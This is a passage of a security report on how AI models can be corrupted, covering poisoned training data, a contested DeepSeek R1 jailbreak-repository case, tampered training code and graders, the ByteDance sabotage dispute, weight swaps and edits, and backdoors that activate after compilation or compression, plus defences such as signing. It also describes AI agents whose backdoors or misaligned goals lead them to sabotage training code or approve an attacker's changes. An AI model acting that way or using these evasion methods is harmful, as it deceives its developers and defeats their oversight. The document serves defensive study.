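An attacker who can supply post-training data can plant behaviour more subtly. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions briefly. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which another model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short answers, such as a temperature conversion or a definition. The researchers then fine-tuned "student" models on these answers and asked the students 50 versions of a question about their favourite leader, country or religion.

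The student models picked up the preference even when they came from a different company than the teacher. The researchers then gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by telling a judge model how the attack worked and what the target was. The judge flagged at most 5.8 percent of the poisoned examples, while a less informed version flagged 7.8 percent of a clean dataset. Removing the flagged examples did not stop the attack, and neither did having another model paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on the remaining data.

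| Target | After removing a random 10 percent | After the informed judge | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing helped, especially against the preference for Stalin, but left the others largely in place. A classifier the researchers trained on samples of the poison stopped only one of the four attacks. The judge caught every poisoned example in several older kinds of attack, so the filters were not simply bad.

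Nobody knows what carries the preference. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a follow-up by the same researchers, suggests that readers of an earlier account were wrong to suspect a few overt examples that the filters had missed, such as the pro-Stalin dataset's repeated use of "forging ahead".

The attack's practical weakness is that it needs a lot of poisoned data. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean data, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for simple triggers. In a version where mentioning Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism, half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned. The attack therefore suits someone who controls a major source of training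 data, such as a supplier or the model that generates the examples, better than an employee who can slip in a few hundred examples.

An attacker can also get past a filter by leaving the model to infer the harmful part. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) demonstrates this with, for example, a model that adopted a Hitler persona after fine-tuning on facts about Hitler. The paper also describes "inductive backdoors", in which neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour appears in the training data, so a search for either would find nothing.

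Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on two of these datasets. The informed judge caught every poisoned example in both. A filter that looked for unusual word frequencies caught all of the Hitler examples but none of those in a dataset about Israeli dishes. The judge's success is less reassuring because the judge had a description of the attack, which a real defender would rarely have.

### The DeepSeek R1 case

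*AI Integrity* presents one case as proof that such attacks already happen outside the laboratory. It states that Pliny the Liberator, who specialises in getting models to ignore their safety rules, "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" by putting malicious text in public code repositories. Its evidence is a 2025 blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline*, by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator.

The post reports that R1 dropped its restrictions after a single sentence told it to look up what Pliny says about "liberating" AI models and then liberate itself. This worked without a live internet connection. The post concludes that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on Pliny's public repository, which contained jailbreaks for more than 25 models. It also points out that a participant in online discussions predicted in July 2024 that poison would take about six months to show up in new models, and that the R1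 result came about six months later.

R1's training data could easily have included text about Pliny, whose work was widely available online. But R1 has a backdoor only if training on the repository caused it to drop its restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report no success rate and no trial of the same prompt with an invented name. They also did not compare R1 with a model trained before the repository existed, and they cite no training records that include the repository. R1's safeguards may have been weak enough for an ordinary jailbreak to work. The post also doesn't show that Pliny published the repository to poison a model.

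In a similar stunt from the same period, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics with the help of text planted online months earlier. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, the model found that text through its search tool. A security researcher quoted in the article classed this as indirect prompt injection, which affects a model while it is running and leaves its weights unchanged. Search was off in the R1 case, so poisoning is a plausible explanation there, but it is unconfirmed.

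### Filtering and provenance

Filters work best when poison has a distinctive form, such as gibberish, a rare string or a fake conversation. They are much weaker against plain prose that states a false rule, and they failed against the attack in *Phantom Transfer*. Developers can also check a document's provenance (where it came from and who could have changed it), which doesn't require them to recognise the poison.

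Graf and colleagues propose three measures for web data that would make their comment attack harder. Developers could strip out comments or filter them separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find newly added text. Developers would lose some useful text, and the measures would not stop an attacker who owns a respectable-looking site.

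The provenance of post-training data is the person, company or model that produced each example. In the note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the effects of advanced AI, recommends keeping tamper-proof records of everything a model trains on. A developer could use these records to filter the data before training, and to trace the source of any problem that an audit finds in the finished model. Forethought suspects that frontier companies do not yet keep such records.

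Hu and colleagues doubt that any developer can guarantee clean data, so they also recommend checking what an agent does. The developer can run it in an isolated environment, restrict the commands it may use and require human approval for risky ones. These measures suit the attack they devised, because the agent must eventually run the attacker's command, whatever the trigger. They would help less against a backdoor that makes a model give subtly biased advice.

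Defences against poisoning also depend on confidentiality. An attacker who knows how a developer filters data can test poison against the filters before posting it, so stealing the filtering code would make a later poisoning attack easier. Graf and colleagues point out that open datasets already allow such testing, because their creators publish both the sources and the filtering tools. Forethought suggests that companies restrict knowledge of their filters even among their own staff. Complete provenance records, which show what a model trained on, would also be valuable to a rival.

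## Corrupting training code, reward signals and machines

At each step of training, many machines run code that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, or how highly they score in reinforcement learning, and adjusts the weights accordingly. An attacker who alters the code, the score or the machines' arithmetic can therefore change what the model learns even when the training data is clean. Most of these attacks require access to the developer's systems or to software the developer installs, but the attacker has to change very little, since one altered line of code can run at every step.

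### How outside code gets into a training run

AI developers don't write most of the software they use to train models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes several layers of this software. Nvidia's CUDA runs programs on the company's chips, PyTorch supplies ready-made parts for building and training models, and libraries such as Megatron Core and DeepSpeed adapt training to very large models. All of these rely on smaller packages, called dependencies, which an installer usually fetches from a public index. Malicious code in any of them runs with the training job's permissions, which must include reading the training data and writing checkpoints.

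An attacker can also compromise the build system, the servers that turn source code into the program that runs, and add harmful code to the finished program. Engineers who read the source code find nothing wrong because the change isn't there. An insider can simply commit a harmful change to the shared code or edit the copy on a machine they can log in to.

The December 2022 PyTorch compromise that RAND cites involved a dependency called torchtriton. PyTorch's developers hosted this package on their own index for nightly builds, the pre-release versions of the toolkit. The attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python software. The installer gave PyPI precedence, so people who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's package.

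According to PyTorch (2022), the malicious program collected the user's name, the machine's name and environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords for other services. It also read up to 1,000 files in the user's home folder and the keys for logging in to other machines, then sent everything to the attacker. It ran only if the user's own code loaded the package, and it did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

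The program skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more and could take at most about 100 MB from a home folder. It could not have taken a frontier model's weights this way, but it could have taken a lot of source code that contains training methods. The login keys might also have given the attacker write access to other machines. Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the uploader denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, which the victims cannot verify.

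Guo and Tomlinson still use torchtriton as an example in their 2026 draft. They also cite NullBulge, a criminal group that poisoned legitimate code repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub in 2024. Neither case shows an attacker altering a model in training. But code that can read an engineer's files can usually change them too, so the access the torchtriton attacker had would often be enough for sabotage.

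### The ByteDance case

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 for interfering with model training. According to iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), ByteDance accused Tian in an internal notice on 5 November of writing and altering code in June and July to attack a research project's training jobs, out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance then sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. The company said the interference had not affected its official projects or other business, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

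Fortune (2024) reported social media claims of up to $10 million in damage, about nine times what ByteDance sought in court. According to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), ByteDance called rumours of more than 8,000 affected chips and losses above $10 million seriously exaggerated.

The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026. iFeng lists the forfeiture of Tian's wages separately from the 500,000 yuan, while Tian says the sum equals three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs. If Tian is right, the award is a poor measure of how much harm the tampering did.

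In a detailed account on a podcast in October 2026, Tian, who now runs an AI start-up, admitted to interfering with another intern's jobs but described this as retaliation against someone who was taking computing resources from others and stopping their programs. On the same day, former colleagues published a far more serious version of events. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) counts five named witnesses, including lead authors of the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku, the two projects they say Tian attacked. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) notes that the colleagues' version is one side's account and that Tian had not publicly answered the new details.

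| | Tian | ByteDance | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | About ten days | June and July 2024 | March to 30 July 2024 |
| Target | One other intern's jobs | A research project's training jobs | LlamaGen, then Goku |
| Method | About five uses of a program that stalled or stopped jobs | Writing and altering code | Altering weights, training code and system files |
| Harm | Wasted time, but no effect on other people's research | 8 million yuan claimed | Months of unreliable runs and debugging |

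The colleagues allege that Tian added noise to the weights of a text encoder, which turns captions into numbers for the image model to train on. They also say Tian reversed the optimizer, so that each step increased the model's error, and doubled the step size while the logs showed normal values.

Doubling the step size can be enough to ruin a training run. In the simplest mathematical model of training, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *s*, where *s* is proportional to the step size. If *s* is 1.2, the factor is −0.2, so the error shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. Doubling *s* to 2.4 changes the factor to −1.4, and the error then grows by 40 percent per step.

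Other alleged changes made the failures harder to trace. Training code normally shuffles the data in a repeatable order, so engineers can replay a run and find where it went wrong. The colleagues say Tian's version shuffled the data differently each time. They also say that, on rare occasions, it made one machine skip its synchronisation with the others, which froze the whole job.

By their account, they discovered the tampering by chance on 30 July, when they noticed altered PyTorch code on one machine while looking into a failed job. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The next day, they found more suspicious code in Tian's personal folder.

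Tian's admission establishes that an intern with ordinary access could disrupt colleagues' training runs. The evidence for a campaign of more than four months is weaker. It rests on named witnesses, who are risking their reputations, and on files that no independent investigator has publicly authenticated. iFeng found that three witnesses' backgrounds matched the projects, which supports their identities but not their allegations. The colleagues' account is also hard to reconcile with ByteDance's statement that official projects were unaffected, because the colleagues describe Goku as strategically important to the company.

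ByteDance sued Tian, but this kind of conduct can also lead to prison. ITHome's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that a Beijing engineer received a sentence of five years and ten months for deleting another team's models and data.

### How ordinary faults give cover

According to iFeng, the Goku team had difficulty because a fault on a few machines could have come from the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. Guo and Tomlinson write that large AI data centres have so many machines that some hardware fails every day, and sometimes every hour. A single failed machine can halt a run that has been going for weeks.

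Deliberate failures are hard to notice against this background. Suppose a cluster averages ten random faults a day. The daily count will typically vary by about three in either direction, so one extra fault a day from a saboteur would not stand out. Even an engineer who knew the normal rate exactly would need about 40 days of records before the increase exceeded two standard deviations, a common threshold for suspicion.

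Some hardware faults cause silent data corruption, in which a processor keeps running but returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Guo and Tomlinson write that many defective chips pass manufacturers' tests and can later spoil calculations or training data. They give no figure for how often this happens.

The damage from flipping one bit of a number such as 0.5 can vary greatly, depending on which part of the number the bit stores. BF16, a format widely used in training, stores each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the precision.

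| Bit flipped | Result | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Last precision bit | About 0.504 | Lost in the normal noise of training |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | Pushes a weight the wrong way without a crash |
| Top scale bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ | Wrecks or halts the run almost at once |

Machines in a large training run regularly combine the model updates they calculate, so an error on one machine can spread to all of them. An occasional small error probably does no lasting harm because later steps correct it. A fault that repeatedly pushes the model in the same direction is more serious, and an attacker would have reason to imitate it.

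Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers changed a model by corrupting the memory of a GPU, the type of chip that most developers use for training. The technique, Rowhammer, accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells. It substantially reduced the accuracy of the models tested, and could be a concern where several customers share hardware.

Compromising firmware, the software built into a device, gives an attacker longer-lasting control. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, so malicious code there can survive reinstalling the system or replacing the disk. Guo and Tomlinson pay particular attention to the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely. An attacker who controlled it could restart machines in the middle of a training run, and each restart would look much like an ordinary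 crash. If a run spans several data centres, an attacker might also intercept or alter the traffic between them.

A saboteur can also slow a training run without introducing any errors. All the machines usually wait for the slowest one before starting the next step. If one of 10,000 machines takes 20 percent longer on every step, the whole run takes almost 20 percent longer, so a 90-day run takes about 108 days. The finished model is sound, so testing it would not reveal the attack. *AI Integrity* excludes attacks that slow AI development from its scope but describes them as quite plausible, especially in an intense arms race between the United States and China.

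Software that recovers automatically from faults limits the damage from all of these attacks. Guo and Tomlinson recommend, for example, recalculating only the lost part of a step when a machine fails. But a system that quietly repairs every failure gives engineers less reason to investigate the causes. Developers therefore need to keep records of faults and look for patterns, such as failures that follow one user or one version of the code from machine to machine.

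### Falsifying the reward

In reinforcement learning, the attacker can leave the code and machines alone and change the score. For open-ended tasks, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a separate reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

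1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

The developer then trains the main model to give answers that receive high scores.

Random errors in the ratings do little harm. Suppose raters choose the better answer 80 percent of the time and an attacker reverses 5 percent of the choices at random. The better answer then wins 77 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). The gap between the two answers' scores shrinks by about 13 percent, but the better answer still scores higher.

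An attacker who concentrates on one topic needs to change far fewer ratings. If 1 percent of the comparisons concern that topic and the attacker reverses 60 percent of them, the better answer wins only 44 percent of those comparisons. A reward model that can recognise the topic will then learn to score worse answers higher on it, even though only 0.6 percent of all ratings have changed. This calculation assumes an idealised reward model. In practice, the main model also has to be trained on prompts about that topic before the false scores can affect its weights.

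Changing ratings usually requires access to the database or the cooperation of the people who supply them. *AI Integrity* describes an exception in which users could coax a deployed model into giving bad answers and then give those answers a "thumbs up". If the developer trains on such feedback, the model may gradually shift. If the developer limited how much each account could contribute, the attacker would need many accounts.

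Ratings and other post-training data are easier to inspect than web text, but *AI Integrity* says developers probably vet them less rigorously, because they expect outsiders to poison the web and may underestimate the threat from their own insiders.

Some developers have an AI model score the answers against a written set of principles. An attacker could influence every score by editing that document. The developer can limit editing to a few people and let many employees read the document, which would make a blatant change easy to spot.

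For tasks with a checkable answer, such as programming or mathematics, an automatic grader assigns the score. In one common method, the model attempts each task several times, and the training code compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts right. A correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. The code reinforces each correct attempt with a weight of +0.75 and discourages each wrong one with a weight of −0.25.

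The table shows how a tampered grader would change these weights if one of the six wrong attempts had a feature the attacker wanted to encourage, such as using a particular software package.

| Grader | Correct attempts | Wrong attempt with the feature | Other wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Inverted: passes only wrong answers | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Constant: gives every answer the same score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
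| Selective: also passes the feature | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 |

Inverting the score makes the model worse, much as reversing the optimizer would. The model learns nothing from a constant score, so the developer pays for computing power without improving it. Engineers should easily notice both problems when they test the model with a different grader. With a selective grader, the model still learns from its correct attempts, so its test results may keep rising while it also learns the attacker's feature.

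An attacker can tamper with a grader using only a few lines of code, and those lines affect every attempt in the run. The amount of data they must corrupt therefore matters much less than it does with poisoned documents. Honest mistakes also help hide the tampering, as they do with machines. Graders often contain errors, and models learn to exploit them, so an engineer who finds a flawed grader will probably assume that a colleague was careless.

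### AI agents with write access

An AI agent that writes training code, restarts failed runs or builds graders needs much the same write access as an engineer. Guo and Tomlinson therefore count agents among a data centre's insiders. Agents already do a lot of this kind of work. *AI Integrity* cites Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and reported that AI wrote all the code Cherny contributed in December 2025.

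An agent could do harm because of a backdoor, a prompt injection or its own misaligned goals. An attack that plants a backdoor in one model could spread to the next. If a developer used an agent like those Hu and colleagues poisoned to work on training code, the attacker could gain access to the successor model's pipeline.

Agents also differ from human insiders in number, because a developer may run thousands of copies of the same model, all with the same flaw. Shared flaws weaken code review. If two independent reviewers each miss 20 percent of harmful changes, both will miss only 4 percent. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, it may miss the same changes, leaving 20 percent undetected. An agent reviewing code written by another copy of its model could do even worse if a backdoor leads it to approve the attacker's changes.

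Insider programmes depend on background checks, observant colleagues and the threat of prosecution, none of which works on an AI agent. But a developer can record every command an agent issues and limit its access to the files it needs for one task, which would be much harder to impose on staff. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. Having a person approve every change an agent makes would be safer, but developers would lose much of the speed they use agents for.

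### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | What it can stop | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned dependencies: install only exact, approved versions | An impostor such as torchtriton | A package that was already malicious at approval | Slower upgrades, including security fixes |
| Reproducible builds: separate machines build the same program and compare results | A compromised build server | Malicious source code | Engineering work to make the results identical |
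| Two-person review of code | A harmful commit by one person | Edits outside the shared code | A wait before each change |
| Separate control of graders | Tampering by the people who train the model | Tampering by the people who run the graders | Delays when researchers need a new grader |
| Firmware checks at start-up | Altered firmware | Chips that miscalculate | Approval of every firmware update |
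| Repeat runs on other machines | Faulty or compromised machines | Bad code that every machine runs | Extra computing power and storage |

Two-person review would probably not have been enough at ByteDance. If the former colleagues are right, much of the tampering was in software installed on particular machines, and nobody submits installed software for review. To find it, a developer has to compare the training software on each machine with an approved copy, as in RAND's gold-image check. This takes little computing power, but it stops researchers from making quick fixes directly on a machine.

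Repeating a random sample of training steps on another machine can reveal corruption without doubling the cost of training. Suppose a machine corrupts one step in 1,000 during a run of 100,000 steps. Repeating 1,000 steps adds 1 percent to the computing cost and has a 63 percent chance of including a corrupted step. Repeating 3,000 raises the chance to 95 percent.

However, the developer must have the exact weights from just before each of those steps, and a frontier model's checkpoints are too large to routinely save thousands of them. The order in which machines add up numbers also affects rounding, so two untampered runs can differ slightly. Developers can fix the order to get identical results, but this usually slows training down. If someone has tampered with the shuffling of the data, as allegedly happened at ByteDance, engineers can't repeat the training exactly until they find that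 change.

Delays are most disruptive in research, where people may change code and graders many times a day. Guo and Tomlinson observe that AI developers often adopt new tools faster than anyone can develop security procedures for them. A reasonable compromise is to apply the strictest controls to training runs for models that will be released, since the code for those runs should change less often, and to rely on login records and automatic comparisons for smaller experiments. Those experiments would remain easier to sabotage, and false results could mislead a developer about how to train its next model.

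## Altering or replacing finished weights

After training, the developer has to move the finished weights from the training cluster to the servers that run the model for customers. Along the way, people and programs store, convert, compress and load the weights file. An attacker who can write to the file at any of these points can change the model, even if nobody tampered with the training data or code.

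### From the last checkpoint to the server

| Step | What happens | Who can usually change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | The training job writes a checkpoint to fast storage | Anyone who can run code under the job's account |
| Storage | Software copies selected checkpoints to cheaper storage | Storage administrators and the copying software |
| Conversion | Engineers translate the model into a format for serving and compile it for a particular chip | Those engineers and whoever maintains their tools |
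| Compression | A program rounds the weights to fewer bits | The same people, plus any outside supplier of the program |
| Deployment | An automated system copies the files to servers | Release engineers and anyone who controls that system |
| Loading | Each server reads the files into GPU memory | Server administrators and, on some shared GPUs, other customers |

The cheaper storage is often object storage, which according to Guo and Tomlinson supports only two basic operations, PUT (store an object) and GET (fetch it). Users can't edit part of an object in place, so anyone allowed to store a file under an existing name can usually replace the file already there. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that attackers could manipulate weights through the software that divides hardware among virtual machines.

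The people who administer the cluster can reach the file at almost every step. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a compromise of the systems they use can spread across a cluster. The think tank compared widely used security standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It found that the standards do not sufficiently cover checkpoint integrity or access, so a developer could pass an audit even if too many accounts can overwrite its models. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

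### Replacing the file or editing it

*AI Integrity* treats a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the genuine one, as the most concerning direct attack. The report cites no experiment on swaps, but Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, show how closely a poisoned model can resemble a clean one. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to sort news articles by topic, and then trained it on poisoned examples. Afterwards, it labelled every test article containing the word "flag" as sports, but its accuracy on ordinary articles fell only from 94.8 to 94.0 percent. Almost all its parameters (99.84 percent) had changed, so comparing the files would expose such a swap at once, but comparing test scores probably would not.

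To swap a frontier model, an attacker needs a substitute that performs about as well. The attacker must either steal the real weights and train them further, or do the extra training on the developer's own machines. Anti-theft defences therefore give some protection against swaps by outsiders, but little against insiders who already have permission to train the model.

Editing a few parameters takes much less. Wang and colleagues also asked five AI models to write backdoors directly into the weights of three networks. The models received the weights and a written instruction, but could not run the networks or see examples of their tasks. All five succeeded on the smallest network, which reads handwritten digits, but only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three. It needed to change six parameters in the digit reader and 0.02 percent of the parameters in another of the networks, a news classifier,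 whose accuracy fell from 94.8 to 94.5 percent.

A cheaper model can do this if it is allowed to test its edits. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave DeepSeek Flash three open models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters and had it implant a rule to label positive reviews negative whenever a lone "§" appears at the end of the prompt. Its early edits often reacted to similar strings such as "§§" as well, so it tested and revised them. Over 18 runs, the finished edits worked on 99.2 percent of positive reviews of the kind used for editing. The runs cost $1.74 and took 16.5 minutes on average. One run changed only 6,144 of 1.24 billion parameters, which is about 12 KB of new data at two bytes per parameter.

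### Whether loss curves reveal an edit

*AI Integrity* considers direct edits a lower priority than swaps because edits leave traces. Weights set to zero are obvious in the file. Adding random noise sharply increases the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Developers routinely record the loss at each checkpoint, so a sudden jump would stand out.

This is convincing for vandalism, but less so for the edits by Liu and colleagues, which were designed to leave the model's other behavior unchanged. They increased perplexity on ordinary text by an average of 0.43 percent. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by only about 0.004, for example from 2.303 to 2.307 for a model with a perplexity of 10. Nobody would notice that change by looking at a loss curve. Average scores on multiple-choice tests changed by 0.07 percentage points. One run lowered a mathematics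 score by 6.25 points, but most did much less damage.

A careful developer could still catch such an edit by running the stored checkpoint on exactly the same text as before. The loss should match the logged value so closely that even a difference of 0.004 would be suspicious. But a developer willing to do this might as well compare the files, which takes less compute and also catches edits that leave the loss unchanged.

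Small, targeted edits are therefore an exception to the claim in *AI Integrity* that direct edits are easy to detect. Swapping in a separately trained model is still the more serious threat in one respect, because that model can carry complicated behaviour. The small edits published so far plant simple rules in small models, such as giving the wrong label after a fixed trigger. Nobody has shown that a few thousand altered parameters could give a frontier model a secret loyalty.

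### Changing what surrounds the weights

Many model files also contain a computation graph, which lists in order the operations to perform on the weights. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added operations to the graphs of two small open models. When a prompt contained a secret phrase, these operations suppressed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The attack's success rate rose from 0 to 62 percent for Phi-3 and 70 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, while responses took only 1.2 percent longer. Checking only the weights would miss this change, so Schulz and colleagues recommend checking the graph as well.

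A compiler then turns the graph into code for a particular chip. It merges and reorders calculations to make the code faster, which causes tiny rounding differences. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built models that amplify these differences when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors did not flag the models. After compilation with three ordinary, unmodified compilers, the trigger worked every time on all six models tested.

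This attack hides a backdoor from tests, but it does not give the attacker access to the developer's systems. The attacker must already be able to supply the model. Differences between the original and compiled versions can also occur without an attack. Chen and colleagues examined 100 popular models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that compiling 31 of them changed the model's prediction on some inputs. A developer that treated every such difference as an attack would have many false alarms.

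### Behaviour that appears after compression

Developers often compress a model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values to save memory. If those values are 0.1 apart, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Two models that behave differently can therefore become identical after rounding.

Compressing a model rounds its weights. An attacker can exploit this by training a model to misbehave, then retraining it to behave well while keeping each weight close enough to its old value that it still rounds to the same number. The full-precision model passes its tests, but compressing it brings the bad behaviour back.

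Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, demonstrated this with GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers. The compression method they attacked was too complicated for them to calculate exactly how much each weight could change, but estimates were enough. Across three models and nine versions of the format, compression increased the rate of insecure code by up to 88.7 percentage points.

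The consequences could be worse in a specialised model. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) trained English-to-Ukrainian translation models on synthetic military messages. At full precision, the backdoored models made no measured errors in telling friend from foe, but after compression they swapped the two in up to 85 percent of cases. The attack survived some compression methods better than others, so an insider who knows which method the developer uses has an advantage over an outsider who has to guess.

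An attacker who controls the compression program can tamper with a model without preparing it in advance. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites an attack that uses a compromised tool to control whether weights are rounded up or down. The paper's own attack uses an adapter, a small file of extra weights that a user loads alongside the model, and changes neither the model nor the tool.

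The obvious response is to run safety tests on the compressed and compiled version that customers will use, since testing only the original checkpoint would miss backdoors that compression or compilation activates. Tests of the final version should catch misbehaviour that appears on ordinary inputs, as in the translation models, but will probably miss a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know.

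### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also change a model after a server has loaded it, using the Rowhammer technique to flip bits in GPU memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. They then arranged for another user's model to occupy the vulnerable memory. One flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

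As with BF16, the damage depended on which bit flipped. These models used FP16, another 16-bit format. Flipping its top scale bit multiplies a typical weight by 65,536. Flipping the precision bits had almost no effect on accuracy.

The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and the GPU's memory error correction had to be off. Error correction repairs a single flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two. Nvidia recommends it as the main defence, but it slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10 percent in the 2025 tests.

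Error correction is no longer enough to protect the A6000. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on that GPU with error correction off, compared with 16 in the earlier attack. With error correction on, the attack caused an uncorrectable memory error about once an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until someone reset it. The attack also used multiple flips to gain full control of the host computer, which would let an attacker alter anything in its memory.

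Neither attack worked on the tested GPUs that had high-bandwidth memory, the type that large AI data centres rely on. Lin and colleagues also found no bit flips on the newer workstation GPUs they tested. For now, these attacks threaten people who rent older workstation GPUs more than they threaten frontier developers. Giving each customer a whole GPU, as Nvidia's confidential computing mode does, also prevents one customer from corrupting another's model this way. A model that suddenly gets nearly everything wrong is easy to notice, so an attacker who wanted to plant hidden behaviour would have to flip particular bits without breaking the model.

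### How hashes and signatures work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. SHA-256, which is widely used, turns the word "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba. "Hello", which differs by a single bit, produces a string that begins 185f8db3.

A hash does not reveal tampering if the attacker can replace both the file and the recorded hash. Model signing solves this with a pair of keys. The developer uses a private key to sign the release, which might consist of three files (the weights, the computation graph and the settings), and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

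1. When the release is ready, a program hashes each file and lists the results. The hash of the weights begins 2cf24dba.
2. Two release managers confirm that these are the files the company tested, then sign the list with the private key.
3. Before loading the model, each server checks the signature on the list and hashes its own copies of the files.
4. If someone has edited one parameter, the server's hash of the weights might begin 185f8db3. It does not match the list, so the server refuses to load the model.

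The attacker could write the new hash into the list, but then the signature would no longer match. *Sentry* (2025) describes a scheme in which the signature comes with the public key or chain of certificates that the recipient needs to check it.

Large models are inconvenient to check. A machine that hashes 2 GB per second needs about 17 minutes for a 2 TB model, although several machines can share the work. A server that checks a file only on download will not detect later changes to the copy on disk. *AI Integrity* recommends periodically comparing the models in service with their reference hashes and requiring several people to approve each deployment.

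Training is harder to protect because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. The developer can still sign each checkpoint as the training job saves it and check the signature before training resumes. This detects tampering with the stored file, but not tampering with the training steps between checkpoints.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since someone with the key signed them. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned through web text could carry a valid signature, because they had their backdoors before anyone would have signed them. So could a model whose backdoor appears only after compression.

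An attacker who steals the private key can sign a substitute model, and every server will accept it. Keeping the key in a device that signs files but never reveals the key makes theft harder. The model-signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, also supports "keyless" signing, in which the signer logs in and receives a short-lived certificate. This leaves no long-term key to steal, but someone who takes over the signer's account can still sign a substitute model.

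Signatures also cover only the files the signer included. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that format a model's input. People often change these templates after signing the weights. Signing and checking the whole release stops this attack, but the paper reports that open model-sharing sites rarely do so. Adapters need signatures too, because a signature on the weights alone doesn't cover them.

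Legitimate conversions are harder to handle. Compressing a 2 TB model from 16 bits per weight to four produces a file of about 0.5 TB with a different hash, so the original signature does not cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) takes its title from this problem. The developer has to sign the new file as well, so it has to trust whoever made it. As with reproducible builds, a second team could repeat the conversion and compare hashes. This would expose a tampered tool if the teams obtained their tools independently, but not the backdoors that Egashira and colleagues made, because compression activates those even when the tool is untampered.

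Once a server has loaded the model, checking the file on disk can't detect changes to the copy in memory. The developer could periodically hash the weights in memory, but serving software often splits them among several GPUs and rearranges them, so each piece would need its own reference hash.

### Signing and attestation in 2026

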